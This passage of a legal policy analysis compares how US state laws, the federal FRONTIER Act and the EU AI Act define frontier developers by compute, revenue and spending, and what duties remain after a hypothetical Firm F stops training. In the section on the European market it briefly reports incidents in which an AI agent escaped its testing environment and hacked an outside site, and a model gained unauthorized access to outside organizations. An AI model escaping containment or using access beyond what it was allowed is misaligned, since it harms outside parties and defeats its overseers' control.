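In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations, which must align with any definition in federal law as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

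Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026, without waiting for the report. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and add outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects it to pass in similar form.

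Because the definition covers any company that "has trained" a model above the threshold, lowering the threshold would also apply to past training. Unless the legislature added a starting date, every company that had ever trained a model using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer as soon as the change took effect, including companies that had stopped training years before. Most would have had no reason to record how many operations they used.

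The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. This makes sense if the main worry is that growing computing budgets will bring ordinary models under the law, as Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests they could. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite problem. If dangerous abilities become available below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

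A threshold could also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and estimate that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If a law kept applying that test after training, the test would also work as an exit rule. With the largest run at 9.4×10^26 and growing 4.3-fold a year, Our World in Data's long-run rate for notable models, Firm F's model would drop out in about six months, while still on sale. Companies would find the test hard to apply because it depends on computing figures that their competitors keep secret.

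### The case for keeping a computing trigger

The strongest reason to keep the computing trigger is that a developer can measure computing before release. Tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test, and they can miss an ability that users later discover with better instructions or tools. Revenue may arrive only after the model is in public use. Spending can also be measured in advance, but it depends on prices and accounting choices. A law that requires precautions during training needs a trigger that can be applied by then, and computing is the obvious candidate.

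*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, favored computing over other measures of development cost but recommended combining it with other tests for most purposes. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Combining a lower computing threshold with a capability test would be reasonable, because a developer would know early that it might be covered and could later show that a particular model was harmless.

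The computation counted for a finished model never falls, even as newer models far surpass it. Under the state laws, a company that has stopped training can therefore escape the heavier duties only if it no longer meets the size test.

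## Size tests and their look-back windows

The three state laws measure a developer's size once a year, by revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act would measure it every month, by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. For a company that stops training, the choice between these designs can shift the end of the heavier duties by more than a year, or determine whether they end at all.

### Revenue in the preceding calendar year

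Under the New York State Senate's text, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes California's test as identical, and Illinois uses the same figure and period. The definition covers all revenue, not only revenue from AI or from customers in the state. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised $3 billion but sold nothing has no revenue to count.

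Firm F took in $800 million in 2026, so it is large throughout 2027. In 2027 it takes in $400 million, and on 1 January 2028 it stops being large, six months before it closes the service. Its revenue of $300 million in 2028 keeps it below the threshold in 2029, and after that it has none. (In Illinois, its size matters only if "trains" covers a company that has already finished training.)

Because a company's status changes only on 1 January, it can lag well behind its revenue. A company that makes its first sale in January 2027 and takes in $3 billion by December is not large until 2028. If its sales then collapse, it is still large for the rest of 2028. A company whose revenue alternates between $480 million and $520 million from year to year changes status every year, because the same threshold applies to entering and leaving.

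New York's duty to publish a risk framework has no grace period for companies that have just become large. A company whose December sales push its annual revenue past $500 million owes the framework on January 1, probably before its accountants have closed the books. Most companies that close to the threshold would know by autumn that they were likely to cross it.

New York also leaves "gross revenues" undefined, so a developer's measured size could depend on the wording of its contract with a cloud provider. Suppose the provider sells $600 million of access to the developer's model and keeps $150 million as commission. Under ordinary accounting rules, the developer reports $600 million if it is the real seller and the provider is only its agent, but $450 million if the provider is the real seller.

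### A developer with a rich parent

Suppose that a supermarket group with $2 billion in annual revenue owns Firm F. The state laws add the group's revenue to Firm F's own, so Firm F is still large in 2028 and in every later year in which the group takes in more than $500 million. In California, Firm F would remain large even after its service had closed, its weights were in storage and nobody at the company worked on AI. New York's act excludes models that are only stored, so it may stop applying at that point.

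An independent Firm F with the same model would have the heavier duties for only one year after training ended. A supermarket's sales are a fair measure of what the group can afford to spend on compliance, but they are unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

The definition also does not specify when a firm's affiliates are determined. If the group buys Firm F on 1 July 2028, "its affiliates" could mean the ones Firm F has on that date or the ones it had in the preceding year. The first reading is more natural. Under it, Firm F would become large on the day of the sale because of the group's 2027 grocery revenue, and a developer that left a group would stop being large on the day it left. The second reading would delay both changes until at least the following January.

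Sales within a group could also count twice. If a laboratory sells $300 million of services to a parent that has $400 million in revenue from outside customers, adding their revenues gives $700 million, while the group's consolidated accounts show $400 million. New York's word "collectively" fits either method. The consolidated figure seems better because the $300 million never came from outside the group.

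### The 36-month rolling sum

The FRONTIER Act has two tiers above the ordinary frontier developer, and a company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter either.

| Tier | Gross revenue in the preceding 36 months | AI-related development spending in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

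Both amounts include affiliates. They are totals for the whole period, so the large tier's revenue test requires an average of only about $1.4 million a month. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts the number of companies in the very large tier at roughly five.

The spending test is a rolling sum. If s(i) is the spending in month i, the amount that counts on the first day of month m is

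S(m) = s(m−1) + s(m−2) + … + s(m−36)

and a month later it is

S(m+1) = S(m) + s(m) − s(m−36).

Each month, the latest month's spending enters the sum and the oldest month's drops out. Revenue is calculated the same way. The bill sets the calculation for the first day of each month, so a company that qualifies on 1 March presumably keeps the status for all of March.

On 1 January 2027, Firm F's window holds all 36 months of its spending, or $3.6 billion. This is the highest total it ever holds, so Firm F never comes near the very large tier. If Firm F spends nothing more, the total falls by $100 million a month. On 1 March 2029, the window still includes the spending from March to December 2026, which is exactly $1 billion. That meets the test, which is "not less than" $1 billion. On 1 April, the total is $900 million and Firm F leaves the large tier, 15 months later than under the state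 laws.

A company that spends at a steady rate for at least three years and then stops will pass the spending test for another 36 − T/s months, where T is the threshold and s is its former monthly spending. Firm F will pass for another 26 months, until 1 March 2029, and leave the tier a month later. A company that had spent $500 million a month would pass for 34 months, and one that had spent $30 million a month for less than three. The bill therefore regulates the companies that spent the most for the longest time after they stop, up to a limit of three years. This is sensible if heavy spending leaves behind more dangerous models, though spending is only a rough guide to that.

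### A company that stops training but keeps spending

The assumption that Firm F's spending drops to zero matters because the bill counts much more than training. The U.S. House text covers any amount attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". If Firm F spends $30 million a month from January 2027 on guarding the weights and testing the model, the sum falls more slowly and then settles above the threshold.

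| Date | No spending after 2026 | $30 million a month after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1 January 2028 | $2.4 billion | $2.76 billion |
| 1 January 2029 | $1.2 billion | $1.92 billion |
| 1 March 2029 | $1.0 billion | $1.78 billion |
| 1 April 2029 | $0.9 billion | $1.71 billion |
| 1 January 2030 | none | $1.08 billion |
| Every later month | none | $1.08 billion |

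The cutoff is $1 billion divided by 36, or about $27.8 million a month. Firm F would fail the spending test on 1 January 2030 if it spent $27 million a month, but would never fail it at $28 million.

Firm F could still leave the tier through the revenue test. It has no sales after June 2028, so its revenue eventually passes out of the window too. If it earned its 2028 revenue evenly, at $50 million a month, the window would hold exactly $50 million on 1 June 2031. The test requires more than that, so Firm F would leave the tier on that day despite its spending. But any other line of business that brought in $1.4 million a month would keep it in the tier indefinitely. Interest on the cash it would need to pay for this security might do the same, since the bill does not define gross revenue.

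Firm F probably would not spend $360 million a year on a model that earned $300 million in its last year on sale. A more likely case is a company that gives up frontier training but keeps making smaller AI products. Employing about a thousand engineers at $333,000 a year each would keep its spending at about $1 billion over 36 months. The company would remain a large frontier developer because of one old model and its spending on unrelated work.

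The drawback of including security and evaluation is that a company that has stopped training can keep its status longer by guarding its weights properly than by neglecting them. They are probably included because a company could otherwise describe much of its research as safety testing and leave it out of the count. A narrower rule could avoid both problems by excluding security and evaluation only after a company had trained nothing for, say, a year.

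The same definition determines which of a parent company's spending counts. Under the federal test, the supermarket group's revenue would not by itself keep Firm F in the large tier, because Firm F would still fail the spending test on 1 April 2029. But the definition covers AI of any kind, so if the group spent $30 million a month on AI systems to forecast demand and route its trucks, that spending would count, and Firm F would stay in the large tier as long as it continued. This assumes that the bill's poorly drafted definition of an affiliate covers a direct owner.

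### What counts as spending, and when

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company treats them in its accounts. This matters most for chips. Suppose a company buys a $1.8 billion training cluster in January 2026 and spreads the cost evenly over six years in its accounts. It records an expense of $25 million a month, or $900 million over 36 months, which is below the threshold. Under the bill, the whole $1.8 billion counts in January 2026. The company passes the spending test from 1 February 2026 until the end of January 2029, when the entire amount drops out of the look-back window, even if the cluster is still running.

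The list of activities does not mention the cost of answering customers' questions, a large expense for any company with a popular model, and "development" probably does not cover it. But companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost. A company could divide it by hours used or by the purpose for which it bought the chips, and get quite different totals.

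Spending is also harder for outsiders to check than revenue. Listed companies publish audited revenue figures, but not a figure for AI security and evaluation. The federal test is therefore worse than California's existing test on outside verifiability, which is one of the California Department of Technology's criteria for reviewing the state's definitions. The monthly calculation adds some work for companies near the threshold, which would have to keep a running count, but companies far above it could skip it.

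After a company first qualifies as large, it has at least 90 days to publish a risk framework. Because of the word "first", a company that leaves the tier and returns might not get another 90 days. If Firm F resumed training in 2031 and crossed $1 billion again, its original 90 days would have ended years earlier, and it would have to publish the framework immediately.

The Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, as with the computing threshold. A spending threshold of $1.5 billion would release Firm F on 1 November 2028 if it had stopped spending altogether. If it were spending $30 million a month, it would leave on 1 August 2029 instead of waiting for its revenue to run out. This is a clumsy way to help a company that has left the field, because raising the threshold would also release active developers of the same size.

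### Tests based on the cost of computing

Several American bills from 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on computing for its models. Spending is more closely tied to training than revenue is, and a spending test also covers a well-funded laboratory with no customers. The bills differed mainly in whether past spending ever stopped counting toward the threshold.

New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, applied its $100 million test for large developers to computing costs "in aggregate in training frontier models". This running total had no time limit, so a company that spent $60 million in 2026 and $60 million in 2031 would have passed $100 million in 2031 and could never have gone back below it.

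For most companies, this size test would have added nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) reproduces the accompanying definition of a frontier model, which already required over $100 million of computing unless the model was distilled from a larger one, so a company that had trained even one non-distilled frontier model was already large. The test made a difference only for companies that had only distilled models, for which the minimum cost was $5 million per model. Such a company could have distilled 19 models at $5.2 million each without counting as large, but a twentieth would have brought its total spending above $100 million.

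Illinois legislators considered a similar test in a bill separate from the one they enacted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), HB 3506, defined a developer as a person that had trained at least one foundation model with computing that cost at least $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The test had no look-back window either, but the bill did not specify the date of the prices. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 56 million hours for Firm F's run. At $2 an hour, that comes to $111 million. If the market price later fell below $1.80 an hour, Firm F could argue that its model no longer cost $100 million at prevailing prices, so it was no longer a developer. A court might well reject this argument, since "has trained" points to the time of training, but the drafters could have prevented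 it by specifying the date of the prices.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses the same wording, valuing computing at the market price "at the time that the computing power was used", but it also has a look-back window. A large developer must have developed a foundation model that used at least $5 million of computing and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models that used at least $100 million in total. At $2 an hour, Firm F would qualify when it finished its model and would drop out 12 months later, by the end of 2027. At $1.50 an hour, the run would cost $83 million, and Firm F would qualify only if it had developed other models in the same 12 months.

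A twelve-month look-back window is short for an activity that comes in bursts. A company that finished one $150 million model every 15 months, and little else, would be a large developer for a year, then fall outside the definition for three months until it finished the next model. During those three months, it would have no obligations under the bill, even though it was in the middle of its most expensive training run.

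New York's March 2026 amendment replaced the running total with the $500 million revenue test. The stated reason for the whole amendment was consistency with California, and Morrison Foerster expects it to ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. New York adopted the one-year window along with the rest of California's definition, and nothing suggests that it separately considered how long a company should stay large. Morrison Foerster describes the new test as narrower, which is true at any given moment for companies with little revenue. The change in duration is at least as important. Under the original test, Firm F would have stayed large permanently, assuming its computing cost $111 million, but under the current test it stops being large after 2027.

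### From one year of revenue to three years of spending

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with size tests much like those of the states. To count as a large frontier developer, a developer and its affiliates needed more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The wording was probably borrowed, since some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost verbatim from SB 53, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

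The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the draft, unlike the state laws, set a minimum revenue for ordinary frontier developers too. A company that had trained a model above the computing threshold counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million in the preceding year. A developer could therefore have left the draft's scope entirely, which is not possible under California's law. Firm F would have been a large frontier developer in 2027 and an ordinary one in 2028 and 2029. On 1 January 2030, after a year without revenue, it would have had no status under the draft, although it still held the weights.

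The same condition caused a more serious problem. The Canary Institute's earlier commentary, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), objected that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a frontier model without having to report to anyone. Its example was Safe Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which had raised over $3 billion.

By the time the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they had removed the revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers and added the spending tests for the higher tiers. They kept the $50 million figure but moved it to the large tier and spread it over three years instead of one, which cut the required average annual revenue by two-thirds. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the changes as a fix for what its author had called the "Ilya loophole".

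A laboratory with no revenue would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it still would not count as large, however much it spent. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this criticism of the top tier in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, and so would not count as very large. Such a company would also fail the $50 million test for the large tier and would owe only the basic duties.

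King proposes that either $5 billion in revenue or $10 billion in spending should be enough for the very large tier. This would cover the research company, but it would also make the tier harder to leave, since a company would have to fall below both figures. An either-or rule would work badly for the large tier, because any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years would be large, however little it spent. Firm F would stay in the tier until June 2031 after spending nothing since 2026. Keeping only the spending test for the large tier would be simpler, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI in three years can afford to write a risk framework and pay an auditor.

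The policy analyst Dean Ball's model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), already contained a similar test. It required a safety framework from any AI developer that, with its affiliates, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months, "measured on a rolling basis". It had no revenue test or computing threshold. Ball's bill is probably the model for the large tier, because both use the same amount and period, although the sponsors do not credit it in their press release or summary.

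Ball's definition of spending was narrower, covering only expenditure recognized under standard US accounting rules and predominantly attributable to frontier AI research and development, including staff and data. A supermarket's forecasting software would not have counted, and a company that had turned to small specialized products could have left the law's scope after three years. New developers would have had 120 days to publish a framework, starting when audited financial statements first showed they had crossed the threshold. This test is slower than a monthly one but easier to verify. It is unclear whether security spending would count, because the definition does not mention it and guarding a finished model is hard to describe as research.

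The sponsors have explained why they moved to a spending test but not why the window is 36 months. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the cosponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to substantial research and development investments would spare smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape". That reason would apply equally to a window of one year or five. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the 36 months without explanation. Three years may have seemed long enough to smooth out uneven spending on chips and training runs. If so, the 27 months for which Firm F stays large after it stops training are a side effect of how the rule measures spending, and nobody has publicly defended them as the right length of time to keep watching a company that has stopped training.

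## The European Union: duties that follow the model on the market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and those duties depend mainly on the model's capabilities. The provider's revenue and spending, which determine whether the heavier American duties apply, make no difference. Shrinking does not release a company from the heavier EU duties, which apply only to models it places on the European market.

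### Who counts as a provider

A provider is a person or organization that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. The provider can be based anywhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, interprets the definitions. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

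Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market by selling access over the internet, uploading the weights to a public site or building the model into its own chatbot. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that supplies its model only outside the EU is still the provider if a customer builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. If the company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead.

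A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, and most must also keep technical documentation. Heavier duties apply only to a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

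The guidelines also specify how to count training compute in several cases that the American texts do not address. Providers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and include the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. They may leave out recalculation done to save memory and the training of the larger model in a distillation. An estimate is acceptable if it is accurate to within 30 percent.

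### When the duties begin

The European Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins at the start of the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after it goes on sale, belongs to the same life cycle and does not create a new model. Suppose a company sells a model trained with 9×10^24 operations and a year later adds 2×10^24 more. The total is now 1.1×10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk for the new version and apparently also for the older one that some customers still use. In California, by contrast, a company whose model crosses the state's threshold through later training can treat the two versions separately.

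The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the total computation before training starts, because they plan large runs well ahead. A company that plans to use 2×10^26 operations and sell the model in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring how much computation it has used and expects to use.

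A company with an unreleased model could challenge this early start by arguing that it has no duties yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a company does not fully meet the definition of a provider until it places a model on the market. In response, the Commission can point to the Act's two-week rule, which covers models that "will" meet a threshold, and to recitals that call for risk reduction and security throughout a model's life cycle.

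Whether a model is on the European market may soon matter in practice. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI about an agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission would have an easier case over a model already on sale in Europe than over one that had never been released.

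### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations can try to show that the model does not present systemic risk. Under the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider can present these arguments "with its notification". The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and the heavier duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not count, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still has to be managed. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

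The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a model were designated on 1 March 2027, the provider could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again from 1 June 2028. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the Commission may decline to reassess.

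This procedure does not cover a model classified because of its computing. Oddly, a model that the Commission designated despite its lower computing total therefore has a clearer way to lose its classification than one that exceeded the threshold. Suppose a company sold a model trained with 3×10^25 operations in 2025. A competitor that notified the Commission of an equally capable model in 2027 could argue that the model was far behind the leading ones. The first company could make the same argument about its own model by then, but it would have notified the Commission two years earlier.

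The Act gives the first company some support. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the guidelines accept that this level will rise over time. The Commission must also keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date, which suggests that models can come off it. But the Act ties rebuttal to the notification and provides for later reassessment only after a designation, so a court could infer that the drafters meant to exclude reassessment in other cases. The Commission would probably have to consider a well-supported request for reassessment anyway, but the provider would have no stated right to one and should keep complying in the meantime.

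A higher threshold would be a more reliable way out of these duties. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. That period can be extended by another three months. Unlike the federal official under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

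### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case.

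In the earlier example, an unrelated company adds 2×10^25 operations to a model trained with 9×10^25. That is less than 3×10^25, a third of the original figure, so the company is not a provider. If it had added 4×10^25, it would be one. Because the original model presents systemic risk, the modified version would too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

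If the modifier cannot know or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3×10^24 operations. Under this rule, the company that added 2×10^25 would be a provider. A customer can therefore have duties that it would not have had if the original developer had made the figure public.

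In the EU, a model still has a responsible developer after small modifications, whereas in California and New York such modifications can leave it without one. The original developer remains a provider if it placed the model on the market, and the guidelines imply that its risk assessment should anticipate modifications below the one-third line. But the guidelines do not explain how to treat a series of changes. If three unrelated companies in turn each added 2×10^25 operations to the model, none would pass a third of the original total, although together they would have added two-thirds of it.

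### Stopping, withdrawing and releasing the weights

A provider that stops training a model but keeps selling it keeps the same duties. The guidelines require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life cycle, which they describe as covering its "development, market availability, and use". An unchanged model may need less work because its old test results remain useful, but users can find new ways to misuse it years after training ends.

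Neither the Act nor the guidelines say when the life cycle ends. If the provider withdraws the model and nobody else has a copy, the most natural reading is that it ends when the model is last used. That would include the provider's internal use, at least for services it sells to others. A model that is only kept in storage is no longer under development, on the market or in use, so the continuing duties probably lapse. The Commission could object that a duty to protect a model against theft makes little sense if it ends while the weights still exist.

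The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they securely delete them or make them available for public download. Signatories also don't have to protect the weights if a more capable model is already publicly downloadable. In effect, the duty depends on the remaining risk, and ends once the weights are gone or stealing them would gain a thief little.

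Published weights raise the opposite problem. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, they may keep using it indefinitely, and on a literal reading its life cycle continues for as long as they do. The provider would have to keep assessing the risks of a model it cannot monitor or update. The guidelines require measures that are effective, adequate and proportionate, which might mean retesting the model as new misuse comes to light and warning users. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

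The Commission's strongest powers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall might lead the provider and the main download sites to remove the file, but it would not reach copies on private computers. A court might therefore read the model's life cycle as covering only use that the provider can still influence, although the guidelines do not mention such a limit.

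### How long to keep records

The Act's clearest tail duty is to keep documents. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Because the period starts at launch, only one year would remain if the provider withdrew the model after nine. Providers based in the EU must keep their documentation up to date, but the Act sets no matching retention period for them.

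Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter must keep descriptions of a model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later, so an incident in the ninth year would extend some record-keeping to at least the fourteenth.

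These periods will probably remain voluntary. The Act originally let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, removed that power. Companies that do not sign the Code must still show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's. A company that destroyed its evaluation records soon after withdrawing a model would have difficulty with that comparison.

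### The dates after the 2026 changes

The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

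Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extension depends on when a model entered that market, not when it was trained, so a model trained in 2024 but first placed on the market on 3 August 2025 gets no extra time. The European Commission does not require providers of the older models to retrain them or make them unlearn material when this is impossible for actions already taken, but providers must disclose and justify any such gaps.

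These providers benefit from the broad view of a model's life cycle. If a company launched a model in June 2025 and kept improving it through 2026, the later versions count as the same model and keep the 2027 deadline. A new model trained from scratch would have been subject to the duties immediately. The transition period also gives companies a reason to withdraw aging models before August 2027, since they might then never have to prepare the documents. A company that published a model's weights in 2024 and has since left the field can't withdraw the model this way if people are still using the weights.

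The omnibus added a five-year limit on the AI Office's power to penalize breaches of the rules for certain AI systems it supervises. The limit does not apply to the rules for models. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, for example, the limit covers only breaches of the rules for the chatbot. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends.

### Firm F in Europe

Suppose Firm F is based in the United States and first sells its model in the EU on 1 January 2027. Its training run passed 10^25 operations when it was 5 percent complete, and Firm F should have notified the Commission before then because it had planned to use 2×10^26. From the date of sale, Firm F is the provider of a model with systemic risk. The table compares its position in the EU with its position in California, where status depends on past training.

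| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | provider with the heavier duties | large frontier developer |
| 1 January 2028 | no change | frontier developer, no longer large |
| 30 June 2028, service closes | continuing duties probably end; records remain | no change |
| 1 January 2037 | ten-year record period ends | still a frontier developer |

Firm F owes the heavier European duties for six months longer than the Californian ones because its falling revenue does not matter in Europe. After the service closes, Firm F has little left to do in Europe except keep records and, if it signed the Code, guard the weights until it deletes them or a better model is freely available. In California, however, it keeps the basic status. If the supermarket group bought Firm F, the firm would count as large again in California but would gain no new duties in Europe.

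Revenue does affect the maximum fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the limit as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Firm F could be fined up to $24 million based on its 2026 revenue. Once the calculation uses its 2027 revenue, 3 percent is only $12 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead. That limit would still apply after Firm F had no revenue. Closing the service should not protect Firm F from a fine for a breach committed while the model was on sale.

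If Firm F reopened the service in 2030, the model would be back in use and the continuing duties would presumably apply again. The ten-year record period might not restart, because it runs from when the model first went on the European market.

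## What a firm still owes after it stops training

In Europe, Firm F's duties largely end when it closes its service. The American texts tie duties to several events. Some can no longer happen once a company stops training, while others recur every year regardless. A company can therefore remain a frontier developer indefinitely with almost no duties.

### What triggers each duty

The table sorts the main duties by what triggers them. It draws on the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and texts from the New York State Senate, the Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives.

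| Trigger | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a new or substantially modified model | transparency report | transparency report | transparency report | transparency report |
| The calendar (large developers only) | yearly framework review; summaries of internal-use risk every three months | same as California | same, plus a yearly audit | same, plus a yearly audit |
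| A critical safety incident | report within 15 days | report within 72 hours | report within 72 hours | report within 72 hours |
| Developing, deploying or operating a model (large developers only) | none | disclosure statement, renewed every two years | disclosure statement, renewed yearly | disclosure statement, renewed yearly |
| Creating certain records | keep redacted information for five years | same as California | same, plus audit reports while a model is deployed and for five more years | same as Illinois |

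A company that no longer trains models can still change how it offers an old one. The state laws require a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but do not define the phrase. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples include adding a feature and releasing the weights. Suppose Firm F published its model's weights on the day it closed the service. It would owe a report under the federal bill but probably not under the state laws, because the model would be neither new nor modified, even though the release could not be reversed.

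The calendar duties continue for as long as a company is large. Reviewing the framework for a model that never changes should not take long. The state laws require quarterly summaries of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, so this duty may end once a company stops using its model and has nothing to summarize. The federal bill would require a summary of "an assessment" at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. Read strictly, the bill could require Firm F to report four times a year that nobody uses the model.

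An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries, while a federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its own framework. A company with one stored model could therefore simplify its federal audit by cutting the framework down to what storage requires. It would have to publish a justification for the change and still meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

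Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its size. A model in storage is not running, so it cannot deceive its developer or escape control, and the main risk is theft. In every text, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. California's 15 days, for example, run from "discovering" the incident. But only large developers must have a framework, which includes the duty to describe and follow cybersecurity practices. Once Firm F is no longer large, it must still report a reportable theft that it learns about, but none of these laws requires it to monitor for one. Under the state laws, it would have to report the theft only after also learning that it had led to death or injury, which could happen months later and far away.

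The state laws forbid a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and no specific event has to trigger this duty. If Firm F dismissed its security staff but left its old framework on its website, a regulator could call the page misleading. The federal rule covers only knowing misstatements in a transparency report, so it has little effect once a company stops deploying models.

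California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. A frontier developer must tell these employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. This duty continues after training ends, but only while the company employs such people. New York's act and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent section.

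### Firm F on four dates

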